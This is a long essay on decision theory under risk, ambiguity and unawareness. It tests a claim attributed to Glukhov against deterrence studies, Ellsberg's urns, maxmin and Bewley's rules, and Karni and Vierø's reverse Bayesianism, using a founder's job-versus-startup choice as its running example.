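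The predictions sometimes fail even when the probabilities are known. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.34*u*(2,400) is greater than 0.33*u*(2,500), and the second implies the opposite. No utility function fits both choices, because together they violate independence.

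### Does crime respond to expected reward?

Glukhov writes that a criminal's behaviour is "by no means shaped by the expected reward". In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker proposed that it is. In his model, a person compares honest work with an offence whose expected utility is

*p* × *u*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*Y*)

where *Y* is the gain from the offence, *p* is the chance of punishment, and *f* is the cost of the punishment. The model predicts less crime when *p* or *f* rises, or when honest work pays better.

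*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviews about twenty years of research and finds considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to good opportunities for lawful work, but much less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2018) estimates that a 10 per cent larger police force reduces violent crime by about 3.4 per cent and property crime by about 1.7 per cent.

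More police could reduce crime by putting more offenders in prison or by deterring people from offending. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, found that larger American forces prevent roughly one homicide for every ten extra officers while making fewer arrests for serious crimes, which suggests deterrence. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found clearer evidence of it in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*. After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded Jewish institutions, and car theft on the guarded blocks fell by about 75 per cent relative to other blocks. Even if some thieves moved to other streets, they were responding to the chance of being caught.

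The results for longer sentences vary more:

| Study | Change in punishment | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and McCrary (2017), *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* | Young people in Florida face much harsher sentences from the age of 18 | The odds of offending fall by about 2 per cent |
| Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* | Prisoners released early in Italy must serve the remaining time if they commit another serious offence | Each extra month reduces reoffending by about 1.3 per cent |
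| Helland and Tabarrok (2007), *Does Three Strikes Deter?* | Californians with two serious convictions face a much longer sentence for a third felony | Felony arrests in this group fall by 17 to 20 per cent |

Glukhov's claim is therefore too strong. Offending responds to several components of its expected reward, although often only modestly. These studies don't show that offenders choose the option with the *highest* expected reward, so they are compatible with his observation that most would earn more over a lifetime of lawful work. They also don't show that anyone calculates expected rewards. A thief who walks past a guarded car has compared two options without needing to estimate what a life of crime would bring.

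Becker's model can also accommodate the weak response to longer sentences. Suppose each year in prison carries the same disutility for an offender, but he discounts each later year by a factor of 0.9. Doubling a five-year sentence then raises its present disutility by 59 per cent. With a factor of 0.5, the increase is only 3 per cent. Doubling the chance of punishment doubles the expected disutility in both cases. An economist can thus explain the findings by assuming that offenders care little about the future, but choosing the discount factor after seeing the results makes this a weak test of the model.

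### Behaviour fits too many reward functions

This freedom has no limit if the theorist may also choose how rational the agent is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

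Suppose a man steals cars whenever he can. He may love stealing cars and be good at getting what he wants, hate it and be systematically bad at getting what he wants, or have no preferences and act mechanically. All three descriptions fit everything he does, and watching him in more situations would not show which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description doesn't work either. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so the man who loves stealing and the man who hates it are about equally simple to describe. The mechanical description may be simpler still. This part of their argument is less secure than the theorem because it depends on which computer language is used to measure simplicity, and they rely on an informal idea of a reasonable language.

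They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational, which behaviour alone cannot supply. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage make such an assumption when they require an agent's preferences to satisfy the axioms. They also use a complete set of preferences, which is far more than anyone could observe. If the founder takes the job, the theorist learns only that the job's utility is at least 0.05 plus a quarter of the small firm's, on the scale where a large company has utility 1.

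### Preferences the founder does not have

The founder has to answer the employer by Friday and hasn't decided which option she prefers, so it doesn't help to tell her that her utility function will reflect her preference once she has one. Buchak distinguishes using decision theory to guide one's own choices from using it to assess someone else's, and a summary of preferences seems suited only to the second use.

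The theory can give her some guidance if she finds some comparisons easier than others. In the earlier example, she compared both the job and the small firm with simple tickets, and her answers and the axioms then determined where the venture ranked. The axioms can also show that her preferences conflict and that she has to change at least one. But she needs some firm preferences to begin with, and she may not know whether she would swap the job for a 10 per cent chance of a life she has never led.

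This puts completeness in doubt. If a preference is whatever a person would choose, completeness is trivially true, because on Friday she will do one thing or the other. Most philosophers instead take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on that view, many hold that rationality doesn't require an agent to have a judgement about every pair of options.

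Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose the founder can't rank the job and the venture, and the employer then raises the offer from 100 to 105. If she had been indifferent, she would now prefer the job. If she still can't rank them, her preferences were incomplete.

A theorist can represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions and count one option as better only when all of them agree. Suppose the founder's preferences only narrow the value of a large company to between 1,000 and 2,000. The venture is then worth between 70 and 120. She should take a job worth 130 and refuse one worth 60, but the theory doesn't rank the venture against a job worth 100 or 105. Missing probabilities can also leave options unranked.

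According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that an agent *could* fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other axioms. The founder meets this requirement whether she takes the job or the venture, so failing to compute a number first doesn't make her irrational. But this also partly supports Glukhov, because the founder's preferences don't yet single out a reward function that she could be maximising without knowing it.

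### If utilities are real

Some philosophers, *realists* about utility, think that utilities measure something in the mind, such as the strength of a desire, and don't only summarize preferences. On this view, the founder might want a large company to a definite degree even if she has never compared it with anything. She could also be mistaken about how much she wants it, or prefer the job even though the venture would serve her desires better.

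Buchak distinguishes two readings of the rule to maximise expected utility. The first requires the agent to have preferences that fit *some* utility function. The founder can meet this requirement by being consistent, so premise 1 is false on this reading. The second requires her to maximise the expected value of the utility function she actually has. A realist can make sense of this requirement even when the founder's preferences are inconsistent, and the founder might fail to meet it because she doesn't know her own desires.

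Premise 1 is more plausible on the second reading, but it is still too strong. A person's desires can guide her choices even if she can't put numbers on those desires, as hunger does when she decides how much to eat. Her preferences only need to depend on her desires and beliefs in roughly the right way.

Someone who denies that utilities are real can answer premise 1 more easily but will find it harder to defend reward maximisation as an explanation. If the founder's utilities only describe her preference for the venture, they can't explain it. A realist can use them to explain it, but must then show how the founder's desires produce the right preferences about a kind of life she has never experienced.

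## Outcomes that can be listed but not given probabilities

Suppose the founder is sure of the returns in her table but has no good evidence about how likely the venture's three outcomes are. Savage's theorem lets us infer probabilities from her choices only if those choices satisfy his axioms. But Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people neither follow the axioms nor want to.

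### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg asked people to imagine two urns. Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, so anything from 0 to 100 of them may be red. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each colour. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is that colour, and nothing otherwise.

Most people don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn. But they would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and they would also rather bet on black from Urn II than on black from Urn I. If these preferences reflected probabilities, then

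p(red from II) > p(red from I)

p(black from II) > p(black from I)

The two probabilities on the left add up to 1, and so do the two on the right, so adding the inequalities gives 1 > 1, which means no probability assignment fits the choices. A minority of people prefer Urn I for both colours, and their choices lead to the same contradiction with the inequality signs reversed.

A dislike of risk can't explain the pattern, because every bet has the same two prizes. Assigning a probability to each possible ratio in Urn I doesn't explain it either, because averaging over the ratios gives a single probability of red.

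Another of Ellsberg's examples shows which axiom people break. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown ratio.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| D | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. But C and D are just A and B with the same prize added for drawing yellow. Savage's agent ignores any state in which two acts have the same outcome, so if she prefers A to B, she must prefer C to D.

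Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, but later laboratory experiments found the same pattern. Savage made choices that broke his own axioms, and stood by those choices after reflection. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought that people who choose this way need more practice in following the axioms. Even if he was right, an observer can't recover probabilities from the choices these people make now.

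### Keeping more than one assignment

The founder's position resembles Urn I. Suppose her figures of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 come from a record of all new companies, while a smaller record of companies started by people with her training shows 0.60 for failure, 0.30 for a small firm and 0.10 for a large company. On the second assignment, the venture's expected reward is

0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.10 × 1,000 = 124

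She can't tell which record describes her better, so she can keep both assignments and every mixture of them as a *set of probabilities*. If a mixture gives the second assignment a weight of *w*, the venture's expected reward is 70 + 54*w*, which can be anything from 70 to 124. The job's 100 is within this range.

The set still rules out some probabilities, such as a 90 per cent chance of failure. The venture's expected reward is at least 70 under every assignment in the set, even though its worst outcome is 0. The founder now needs a rule for choosing when her assignments rank her options differently.

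### Choosing by the worst expectation

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that she judge each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. The venture then scores 70 and the job 100, so she takes the job. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility* because the agent maximises the minimum expected utility.

The rule can explain the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's experiment. Suppose a player thinks the proportion of red balls in Urn I lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the prize has a utility of 100. A bet on red or black from Urn I has a lowest expected utility of 40. Either bet on Urn II has an expected utility of 50, so the rule favors Urn II.

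Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived theirs, but they had to weaken the independence condition. Suppose the player splits her stake equally between red and black from Urn I. She gets 50 whatever the colour, so her ignorance of the ratio doesn't matter. She values betting the whole stake on red at only 40, so she prefers the split bet, even though she is indifferent between red and black. This violates the original independence condition, under which replacing half of her bet on red with an equal bet on black should make no difference to her.

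Full independence forbids this. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when the option mixed in has the same value in every state. They also assume that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. Finally, they make the usual assumptions of completeness, transitivity and continuity, and require that an option at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if maxmin represents them with some utility function and some set of probabilities.

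Like Savage's theorem, this one doesn't determine which set the founder should adopt, and the choice matters a great deal. If the player in Ellsberg's example includes every ratio she can't rule out, the lowest expected value of a $100 bet on red from Urn I is $0, so she would rather have one dollar for certain. Few people are that cautious, so a more sensible set has to be narrower, but nothing she knows about the urn determines how much narrower.

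Maxmin also uses only the least favourable assignment for each option. If the founder's second assignment gave the venture an expected reward of 5,000 instead of 124, she would still take the job.

### Moving only when every assignment agrees

Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002) drops completeness instead. Under his rule, the founder prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected reward on every assignment in her set. The venture is worse than the job on the first assignment and better on the second, so she can't compare them.

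Bewley adds an assumption of *inertia*, under which the agent keeps her existing plan when an unexpected alternative appears, unless the alternative is better on every probability assignment. With the same evidence and values, the founder takes the job if she was already going to take it when she had her idea, but starts the company if she was already planning it when the employer surprised her with an offer.

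Sometimes the status quo doesn't settle the choice either. If she is out of work and her present position is worth 20, both options are better than staying there, and the rule permits either.

Inertia protects her from a familiar objection to incomplete preferences. Suppose she has a job worth 105 and chooses haphazardly between options she can't compare. She might swap the job for the venture, and then the venture for a job worth 100, losing 5 through two exchanges that her preferences allowed. A critic could repeat these trades and turn her into a *money pump*, an agent who keeps paying for trades that return her to where she started. With inertia she refuses the first swap, since the venture isn't better than 105 on every assignment.

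Bewley claims only that inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it. For him, a rational person does the best she can for her own interests and values, using reason and the information available. If he is right, Glukhov's first premise fails even when it concerns expected reward, because the founder can act rationally without putting a single number on the venture. An opponent could answer that a founder who keeps her plan by inertia isn't maximising anything. This is true, but then the missing probabilities show only that she doesn't maximise in this case, not that she acts irrationally.

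Bewley also uses the theory to suggest that entrepreneurs may be people with smaller sets of probabilities. If a founder considered only probability assignments close to the second one, she would expect well over 100 from the venture and would start it. Her set might be narrow because she knows more or because she is overconfident, and we couldn't tell which from her decision alone.

### A choice she can defend and a choice she has to make

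Maxmin and Bewley's rule can be used together. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) call a choice objectively rational if a person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. They use Bewley's requirement of agreement for the first kind and maxmin for the second, with the same set of probabilities for both.

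The founder can't convince a sceptical friend that either option is better. She still has to answer the employer by Friday, and if she always follows maxmin, the friend may not be able to convince her she is making a mistake. To connect the two rules, Gilboa, Maccheroni and their co-authors assume that she favours an option with a certain outcome over an uncertain one unless every assignment supports the uncertain one. They call this condition Caution and accept that it is demanding.

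Without it, she could make the final choice with a smaller set, or even a single assignment from inside the set. The midpoint assignment of 0.65, 0.275 and 0.075 gives the venture an expected reward of 97. She would still take the job, but by a margin of only 3, and an assignment slightly closer to the second record would reverse her choice.

### Weighing the worst against the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that also counts the best expectation. The founder scores each option by

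α × best expectation + (1 − α) × worst expectation

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The venture's score is 124α + 70(1 − α), or 70 + 54α. It exceeds 100 when α is above 30/54, or about 0.56. With an α of 0.5 the venture scores 97 and she takes the job, while with 0.6 it scores 102.4 and she starts the company.

This rule can describe both groups in Ellsberg's example. If the proportion of red in Urn I lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on either colour scores 40 + 20α. For both colours, people prefer Urn II if their α is below 0.5 and Urn I if it is above 0.5. Ellsberg favoured a similar rule, in which people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest.

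The founder can calculate her score for the venture before she acts, but no single assignment of probabilities would produce all the scores that the rule gives. With an α of 0.25, a bet on red and a bet on black from Urn I each score 45, as if their probabilities added up to 0.9. Because α describes her attitude, she could not learn from any record of other companies what it ought to be.

All three rules also depend on the limits of the set of probabilities, so the founder has to set those limits fairly exactly, even without trusting exact probabilities. If the second record had shown 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07, the venture's highest expected reward would have been 94. The job would then have had the higher expected reward under every assignment, and the founder would have chosen it under any of the three rules.

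### The argument from betting

Bayesians hold that a rational agent has one probability for each event and revises it as evidence arrives. They can reply that the founder already has such probabilities, whatever she says about her evidence. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, argued that the odds a person will accept measure her degree of belief. If 2 to 1 are the lowest odds at which she will bet on an event, her probability for it is 1/3. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar view independently, and Savage built his theorem on the same idea.

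Ellsberg accepts that this approach works in many cases. He discusses an example from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, in which two cricket captains throw a die to decide who bats first. Australia bats first if the die shows a one, and England does otherwise. Shackle claimed that the only meaningful answer to who will bat first is that we don't know. Ellsberg replies that most people would bet on England and offer good odds. They may also bet on events for which there are no statistics.

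The Bayesian can add that someone whose prices don't behave like probabilities can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose one ticket pays 100 if the company grows large and another pays 100 if it doesn't. The founder prices each ticket at its lowest expected value, 5 for the first and 90 for the second, and agrees to buy or sell at those prices. A bookmaker buys both tickets from her for 95. She must then pay out 100 on one of them, so she loses 5 whether or not the company grows large. She avoids a sure loss only if her two prices add up to 100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

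This argument assumes that she has to buy and sell at the same price. With a set of probabilities, she can have two prices for each ticket:

| Ticket pays 100 if | She buys at no more than | She sells at no less than |
|---|---|---|
| The company grows large | 5 | 10 |
| The company doesn't grow large | 90 | 95 |

The bookmaker now has to pay her at least 105 to buy both tickets, which together pay out 100. If he sells both to her, he receives at most 95 and has to pay out 100, so he can't guarantee himself a profit either way.

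If the founder accepts only bets that have a positive expected return under every probability assignment in her set, any collection of those bets also has a positive expected return under each assignment. The collection therefore cannot lose money in every outcome. One assignment is enough to protect her from sure loss, and adding others only makes her more selective.

A Bayesian might insist that she name one price for each ticket and let the bookmaker decide who buys. She might then say 7 for the first ticket and 93 for the second, but 6 and 94 or 80 and 20 would also be safe. If she gave failure and a small firm a probability of 0.10 each and a large company 0.80, the venture's expected reward would be 808. Those probabilities are absurd for a new company, but they would protect her from sure loss just as well as the figures in her records.

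So the betting argument shows that she can act on *some* number, but not that her evidence supports it. It therefore doesn't refute Glukhov's second premise, that agents in her position lack well-founded numbers. It does challenge his first premise, because a Bayesian founder could pick probabilities, maximise expected reward with them and remain perfectly consistent. Glukhov would have to explain why rationality requires better-supported numbers, and he doesn't.

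Another reason Bewley doubts that everybody has precise probabilities is that people disagree about joint decisions every day but rarely bet on them. If two people with the same goals and information disagree about a decision, Bayesian theory usually implies that they have different probabilities and should be willing to bet with each other. If they have sets of probabilities instead, they bet only when one person's lowest probability for an event is above the other's highest. For example, a founder who gives their company a 0.05 to 0.10 probability of becoming large would not bet with a partner who gives it 0.08 to 0.15, because the ranges overlap. This fits ordinary behaviour, although people may also avoid such bets because they suspect the other person knows something they don't.

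### Sure gains and a toss of a coin

The Bayesian has better objections than the threat of sure loss. One is that the founder can miss a sure gain. Suppose she thinks the chance of red from Urn I lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Somebody offers her a bet that wins 11 on red and loses 10 on black, and then another that wins 11 on black and loses 10 on red. The lowest expected value of each bet is −1.6, so maxmin requires her to refuse both, and Bewley's rule permits it. Accepting both would have earned her 1 for certain. Anyone with a single probability for red would have accepted at least one of them.

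If she knows that both offers are coming, she can evaluate them as a package and accept it. The problem arises only when she doesn't expect the second offer. Missing a gain is less serious than paying to end up where she started, but it is still a disadvantage of using a set.

Raiffa tried versions of Ellsberg's experiment in which players could choose their own colour. A player can then toss a fair coin and bet on red from Urn I if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the proportion of red balls is *r*, her chance of winning is

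½*r* + ½(1 − *r*) = ½

The unknown ratio no longer affects her chance of winning, so she has no reason to prefer Urn II. Ellsberg avoids this by never letting the player choose both the colour and the urn. The founder can't use Raiffa's method either, because she doesn't have the option of choosing a company that would grow large exactly when hers doesn't. If she tosses a coin to choose between the job and the venture, her expected reward is between 85 and 112, and the lowest value in that range is still below the job's 100.

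### Plans that change and evidence that widens the range

Sets of probabilities cause more trouble when information arrives in stages. Suppose a ball is drawn from the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A player wins $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she is told so and then bets on red or black for the same prize.

Before the draw, she compares two plans. If she plans to bet on black, she wins with the black and yellow balls, which always total 60 of the 90, so her expectation is 66.7. If she plans to bet on red, she wins with the red and yellow balls. There are 30 red balls and there may be no yellow ones, so her worst expectation is 33.3. Under maxmin, she plans to bet on black.

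She then hears that the ball isn't yellow, so it must be one of the 30 red balls or one of the black balls, of which there are between 0 and 60. The chance of red is at least 1/3, but the chance of black may be 0, so under maxmin she bets on red. She knew beforehand that she might hear this, yet it makes her abandon her plan. She also switches if she is sure that there are between 20 and 40 black balls, so the change doesn't depend on extreme ignorance.

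She could stick to her plan, but that would go against what maxmin now recommends. She could instead widen her original set until the earlier and later recommendations agree. She has to combine every possible chance that the ball isn't yellow, from 1/3 to 1, with every possible chance that it's red once she knows it isn't yellow, also from 1/3 to 1. Her probability for red then ranges from 1/9 to 1, although she knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. With this wider set, she would plan to bet on red from the start, so maxmin would no longer explain the choices it was meant to explain.

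Bewley's rule has an advantage here. After the news, red is better on some assignments and black on others, so the player keeps her plan. But she needs a good plan to begin with. Bewley gives the example of someone who borrows money without considering that insurance might later become available. By allowing for that possibility, however unlikely, she could have made a plan that was better on every assignment. Nobody can plan a whole life this way, which Bewley attributes to limits of imagination that faster computers wouldn't remove. For people with incomplete plans, he claims only that a sensible person might show inertia.

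Evidence can also widen the founder's range, which statisticians call *dilation*. Suppose she is sure of her first assignment, so the venture is worth exactly 70 and the job is clearly better. A rival company has an even chance of closing this year, but she doesn't know what its closure would mean. If it would mean that customers want something different, the rival closes in 90 per cent of the futures in which her company grows large. If it would mean that there are too few customers, the rival closes in only 10 per cent of them. Assume that her chance of ending up with a small firm doesn't depend on whether the rival closes.

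If the rival closes, her probability of a large company becomes 0.05 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.09 on the first reading, or 0.05 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.01 on the second. The venture's expected reward is then 110 or 30, respectively. If the rival stays open, the figures for the two readings are swapped. Before the news, she prefers the job on every assignment, but she knows that whatever the news is, she will then prefer the venture on some assignments and the job on others.

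A defender of sets can answer that the wider range represents the agent's ignorance more accurately. Before the news, her uncertainty about the rival's fate hid the fact that she didn't know how to interpret it. Raiffa's coin works in the same way. Before the toss, a bet on Urn I has a chance of exactly one half of winning. Once the coin has landed and the player knows her colour, the chance is again between 0.4 and 0.6.

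A Bayesian founder who thought the two readings equally likely would keep her probability of 0.05 after the news and still value the venture at 70. She avoids dilation, but she has no more evidence for equal weights than for anything else about the rival. A founder who follows Bewley's rule also takes the job if she had already planned to. If the news had reached her before she made any plan, the rule would have let her choose either option.

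## Outcomes that cannot be listed in advance

All the rules for sets of probabilities require a complete list of outcomes. With such a list, the founder knew that the venture's expected reward lay somewhere between 0 and 1,000. If she is unaware of an outcome, she can't rely on even these limits. She also loses a guide to further research, because although she can look for a probability she lacks, she won't know to consult a patent lawyer if she has never thought of patents.

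In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) call this condition *limited awareness*. They define a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists had limited awareness in this sense because they had no idea that their factories could warm the whole planet. So does a founder who knows what patents are but forgot about them this week, although a checklist would help the founder and would not have helped the industrialists.

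One example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where conservationists had to decide whether to release a moth that might eat an invasive cactus. A simple table for this decision has two states: the moth eats the cactus or it doesn't. It omits the possibility that the moth also eats native plants and becomes a pest itself. The moth destroyed the cactus and the omission did no harm, but other imported species have caused harm.

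An incomplete list of possible outcomes doesn't always lead to a bad choice. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people responsible could not have counted lower greenhouse gas emissions as an advantage over coal. Steele and Stefánsson think the decision was arguably right, although it didn't take into account one of the best reasons for building the plant.

### Small worlds and the wheel

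Savage used two proverbs to explain why he restricted his theory to *small worlds*, problems that a person has deliberately cut down until she can list everything relevant. Someone who looks before she leaps considers every possible state of the world and every plan for the rest of her life, then chooses one plan for good. Someone who crosses bridges when she comes to them leaves most of this until later. Savage's theory describes the first person, but he thought nobody could live that way, or even plan a picnic that way. He had no general rule for choosing a small world and left it to judgement and experience.

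Ellsberg's urns are small worlds because the rules of the game exclude everything except the colour of the ball, whereas the founder's table is a small world only because she stopped adding rows after the third. She could have stopped too early even if her preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, because the axioms concern only the acts and outcomes she has described.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that any list of possible outcomes must leave some out. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) quotes their example: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." They point out that nobody could discuss that probability before the wheel was invented, and that afterwards there was no uncertainty left.

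This is convincing for an outcome described in detail, but less so for a vague one. People who dragged stones could have bet that somebody would find an easier way to move them, even if they had no idea of a wheel. The founder can't describe the invention that will make her product obsolete, but she can add a row for "some invention makes it obsolete". Vague rows are hard to score, though, because the same invention might ruin her or create a much larger market for her next product.

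### A row for "something else"

The vaguest row is a *catch-all*, which covers everything the founder hasn't listed. Suppose she gives "something else" a probability of 0.02 and an average return of *v*, and scales the other probabilities down. The venture's expected reward is then

0.98 × 70 + 0.02*v* = 68.6 + 0.02*v*

This is more than the job's 100 only if *v* is above 1,570. If she starts from her second record, on which the venture is worth 124, the formula becomes 121.52 + 0.02*v*, and the venture loses only if *v* is below about −1,076. These thresholds change a lot with the probability she reserves:

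| Probability of "something else" | Starting from 70, the venture wins if *v* is above | Starting from 124, the venture loses if *v* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,070 | −2,276 |
| 0.02 | 1,570 | −1,076 |
| 0.05 | 670 | −356 |
| 0.10 | 370 | −116 |

At 5 per cent, a founder who starts from 70 and guesses that *v* is 700 starts the company, while one who guesses 600 takes the job. Neither can give a reason for preferring her own guess, so the choice can depend on an arbitrary number.

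The problem is less serious if the founder can limit *v* without knowing what it covers, as she may be able to do. If she sets up a limited company, puts in savings worth 100, and has nothing else at stake, *v* can't be below −100. Starting from 124, she should then choose the venture unless the probability of "something else" is above 24/224, or about 11 per cent. She can't set a similar upper limit, so a founder who starts from 70 has less protection against a wrong choice.

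The job can also have outcomes she didn't expect. "Something else" affects the comparison only if its probability or average return differs between the two options. If neither differed, it would cancel out and the job would keep its lead over a venture worth 70.

Whether she needs a catch-all row also depends on where her probabilities came from. If she counted earlier companies and averaged their returns, the figures already include whatever surprised those companies' founders, and a catch-all row would count those surprises twice. She needs the row if she listed the outcomes by imagining what could happen, or if her venture might fail or succeed in ways that no company in the record did.

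The economists Karni and Vierø (2014) give the catch-all a formal theory in the style of Savage. In their representation, an agent's choices reveal how likely she thinks she is to discover an unknown consequence and what utility she assigns to consequences she can't describe. For example, suppose the founder trusts the first record for the listed outcomes but would give up the venture only for a job worth at least 75. Her catch-all then adds 5 to the venture's value. A probability of 0.02 with a *v* of 320 would explain this, as would 0.05 with a *v* of 170. To tell which pair is right, she could write down her list, seal it and say what odds she would accept on a bet that the actual outcome won't be on it.

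As with Savage's theorem, though, numbers obtained this way describe her attitude to the unknown and aren't evidence about it. According to Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economist Asen Kochov showed that someone who knows her picture of the world is incomplete may have a set of probabilities rather than a single number.

### What happens to the old probabilities

*Reverse Bayesianism* deals with what happens after a discovery. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out possibilities, so the agent's universe can only shrink. If she gave an event zero probability, no later evidence can raise it. Karni and Vierø wanted a theory in which the universe can also grow.

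One way to list the states is to build them from the agent's acts and consequences, so that each state specifies which consequence every act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each of the four old states splits in two.

The paper's examples of discoveries differ in what was unknown beforehand. Columbus could list sinking or turning back among the possible consequences of his voyage, but he could not list reaching a continent he didn't know existed. The inventors of option trading found a new act, but its consequences, gains and losses of money, were already familiar. French doctors in Panama knew about both the act and the consequence but missed the link between them. They stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away,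 and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water.

Under Karni and Vierø's rule, an agent who discovers a new possibility scales down the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor. If the founder hears about patent claims and gives one a probability of 0.10, her other probabilities fall from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.63, 0.225 and 0.045. A small firm is still five times as likely as a large company. If a patent claim would return −50, the venture's expected reward falls from 70 to 58. If she then learns that the patent has expired, Bayesian updating restores the original figures, so the discovery works like Bayesian learning in reverse.

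Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms that require the agent to follow expected utility theory at every level of awareness. Her ranking of lotteries with known probabilities also must not depend on which acts she has discovered. If a founder considered the job exactly as good as a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of a large company and a 90 per cent chance of failure, she must still think so after hearing about patents. The rule doesn't determine the 0.10, which she has to find some other way.

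The rule is an attempt to extend a conservative principle, that people should not change any probability that new information doesn't directly affect. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether that principle extends to possibilities a person has only just conceived, and their book presents counterexamples. The founder's case can provide another. She hears for the first time that big firms sometimes buy promising young companies to close them. Nobody would do that to a company with no customers, so if she gives this outcome a probability of 0.03, she should take most of it from the probability of growing into a large company. If she takes all of it from there, that probability falls to 0.02, and a small firm is now 12.5 times as likely as a large company.

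A defender of the rule could say that the founder learned a fact about big firms as well as a new possibility, and that the fact changed the ratio. That may be right, but people usually learn something about a possibility when they become aware of it, so the rule will seldom apply on its own.

A possibility that seems new may already have been covered by an old one. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the ordinary Bayesian theory, including its use of catch-alls, and argues that growing awareness means becoming able to make finer distinctions. On this view, the founder's patent claim might always have been part of the row "the company fails". She would then split the 0.70 into 0.60 for ordinary failure and 0.10 for the claim, and leave the other rows as they were. The venture would be worth 65 instead of 58. Both methods are consistent, and she has to decide whether her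 old figure for failure was meant to cover a company that a patent holder closes down.

### Expecting to be surprised

The founder can't predict what she will become aware of next year, because to predict it she would already have to be aware of it. But she can predict that she will become aware of something, since people who enter an unfamiliar business usually do. Much of *Beyond Uncertainty* is about how to reconcile these two facts. Its main modern example is solar radiation management, a way of reducing climate change whose supporters admit that nobody can yet predict the full effects of using it worldwide.

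Steele and Stefánsson accept that new awareness can change a person's beliefs radically and unpredictably, but they argue that *expecting* new awareness has fairly predictable effects, which Bayesian theory can describe with only modest changes. They defend a principle they call awareness reflection. Roughly, a person's present opinion about something she already understands should equal the average of the opinions she expects to have after her awareness grows.

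The founder might think there is an even chance that her first talks with customers will reveal an obstacle she can't now imagine. If they do, she expects to lower her probability of a large company to 0.03, and if they don't, she expects it to be 0.05. Her probability today should then be 0.04. If she adds the 0.01 she removed to the probability of failure, the venture is worth 60 instead of 70. She can make this correction without knowing what the obstacle is.

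She could ask earlier founders how often events fitted none of their early plans, and whether the surprises were mostly good or bad. Their answers would give her some evidence for the size of the correction. So an agent can sometimes learn about surprises in general, as an insurer learns about deaths. But rare large payoffs are a problem here too. If one surprise in a thousand is worth a million, a founder who has questioned fifty people will probably never hear of it.

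### Scoring events nobody foresaw

The best reply to Glukhov on this point is that an agent can have a complete reward function without a complete list of events. If the founder's rule is to count the money she has gained after ten years, it already scores a patent claim, a takeover and a product that doesn't exist yet, even though she hasn't forecast them. She only has to look at her accounts once they have happened.

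The reply also lets her draw up a complete list. She can divide all possible returns into "below 0", "from 0 to 100" and "above 100", and every surprise will fall into one of them. This reduces unawareness to the milder problem of missing probabilities, although she also needs an average return for each group, and the last group has no upper limit. Her probabilities for the groups may also be very poor, since she can't think of some of the ways she could end up in each.

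So if premise 1 means that an agent needs a scoring rule beforehand, unforeseen events are no obstacle, as long as the rule measures something broad enough to cover them.

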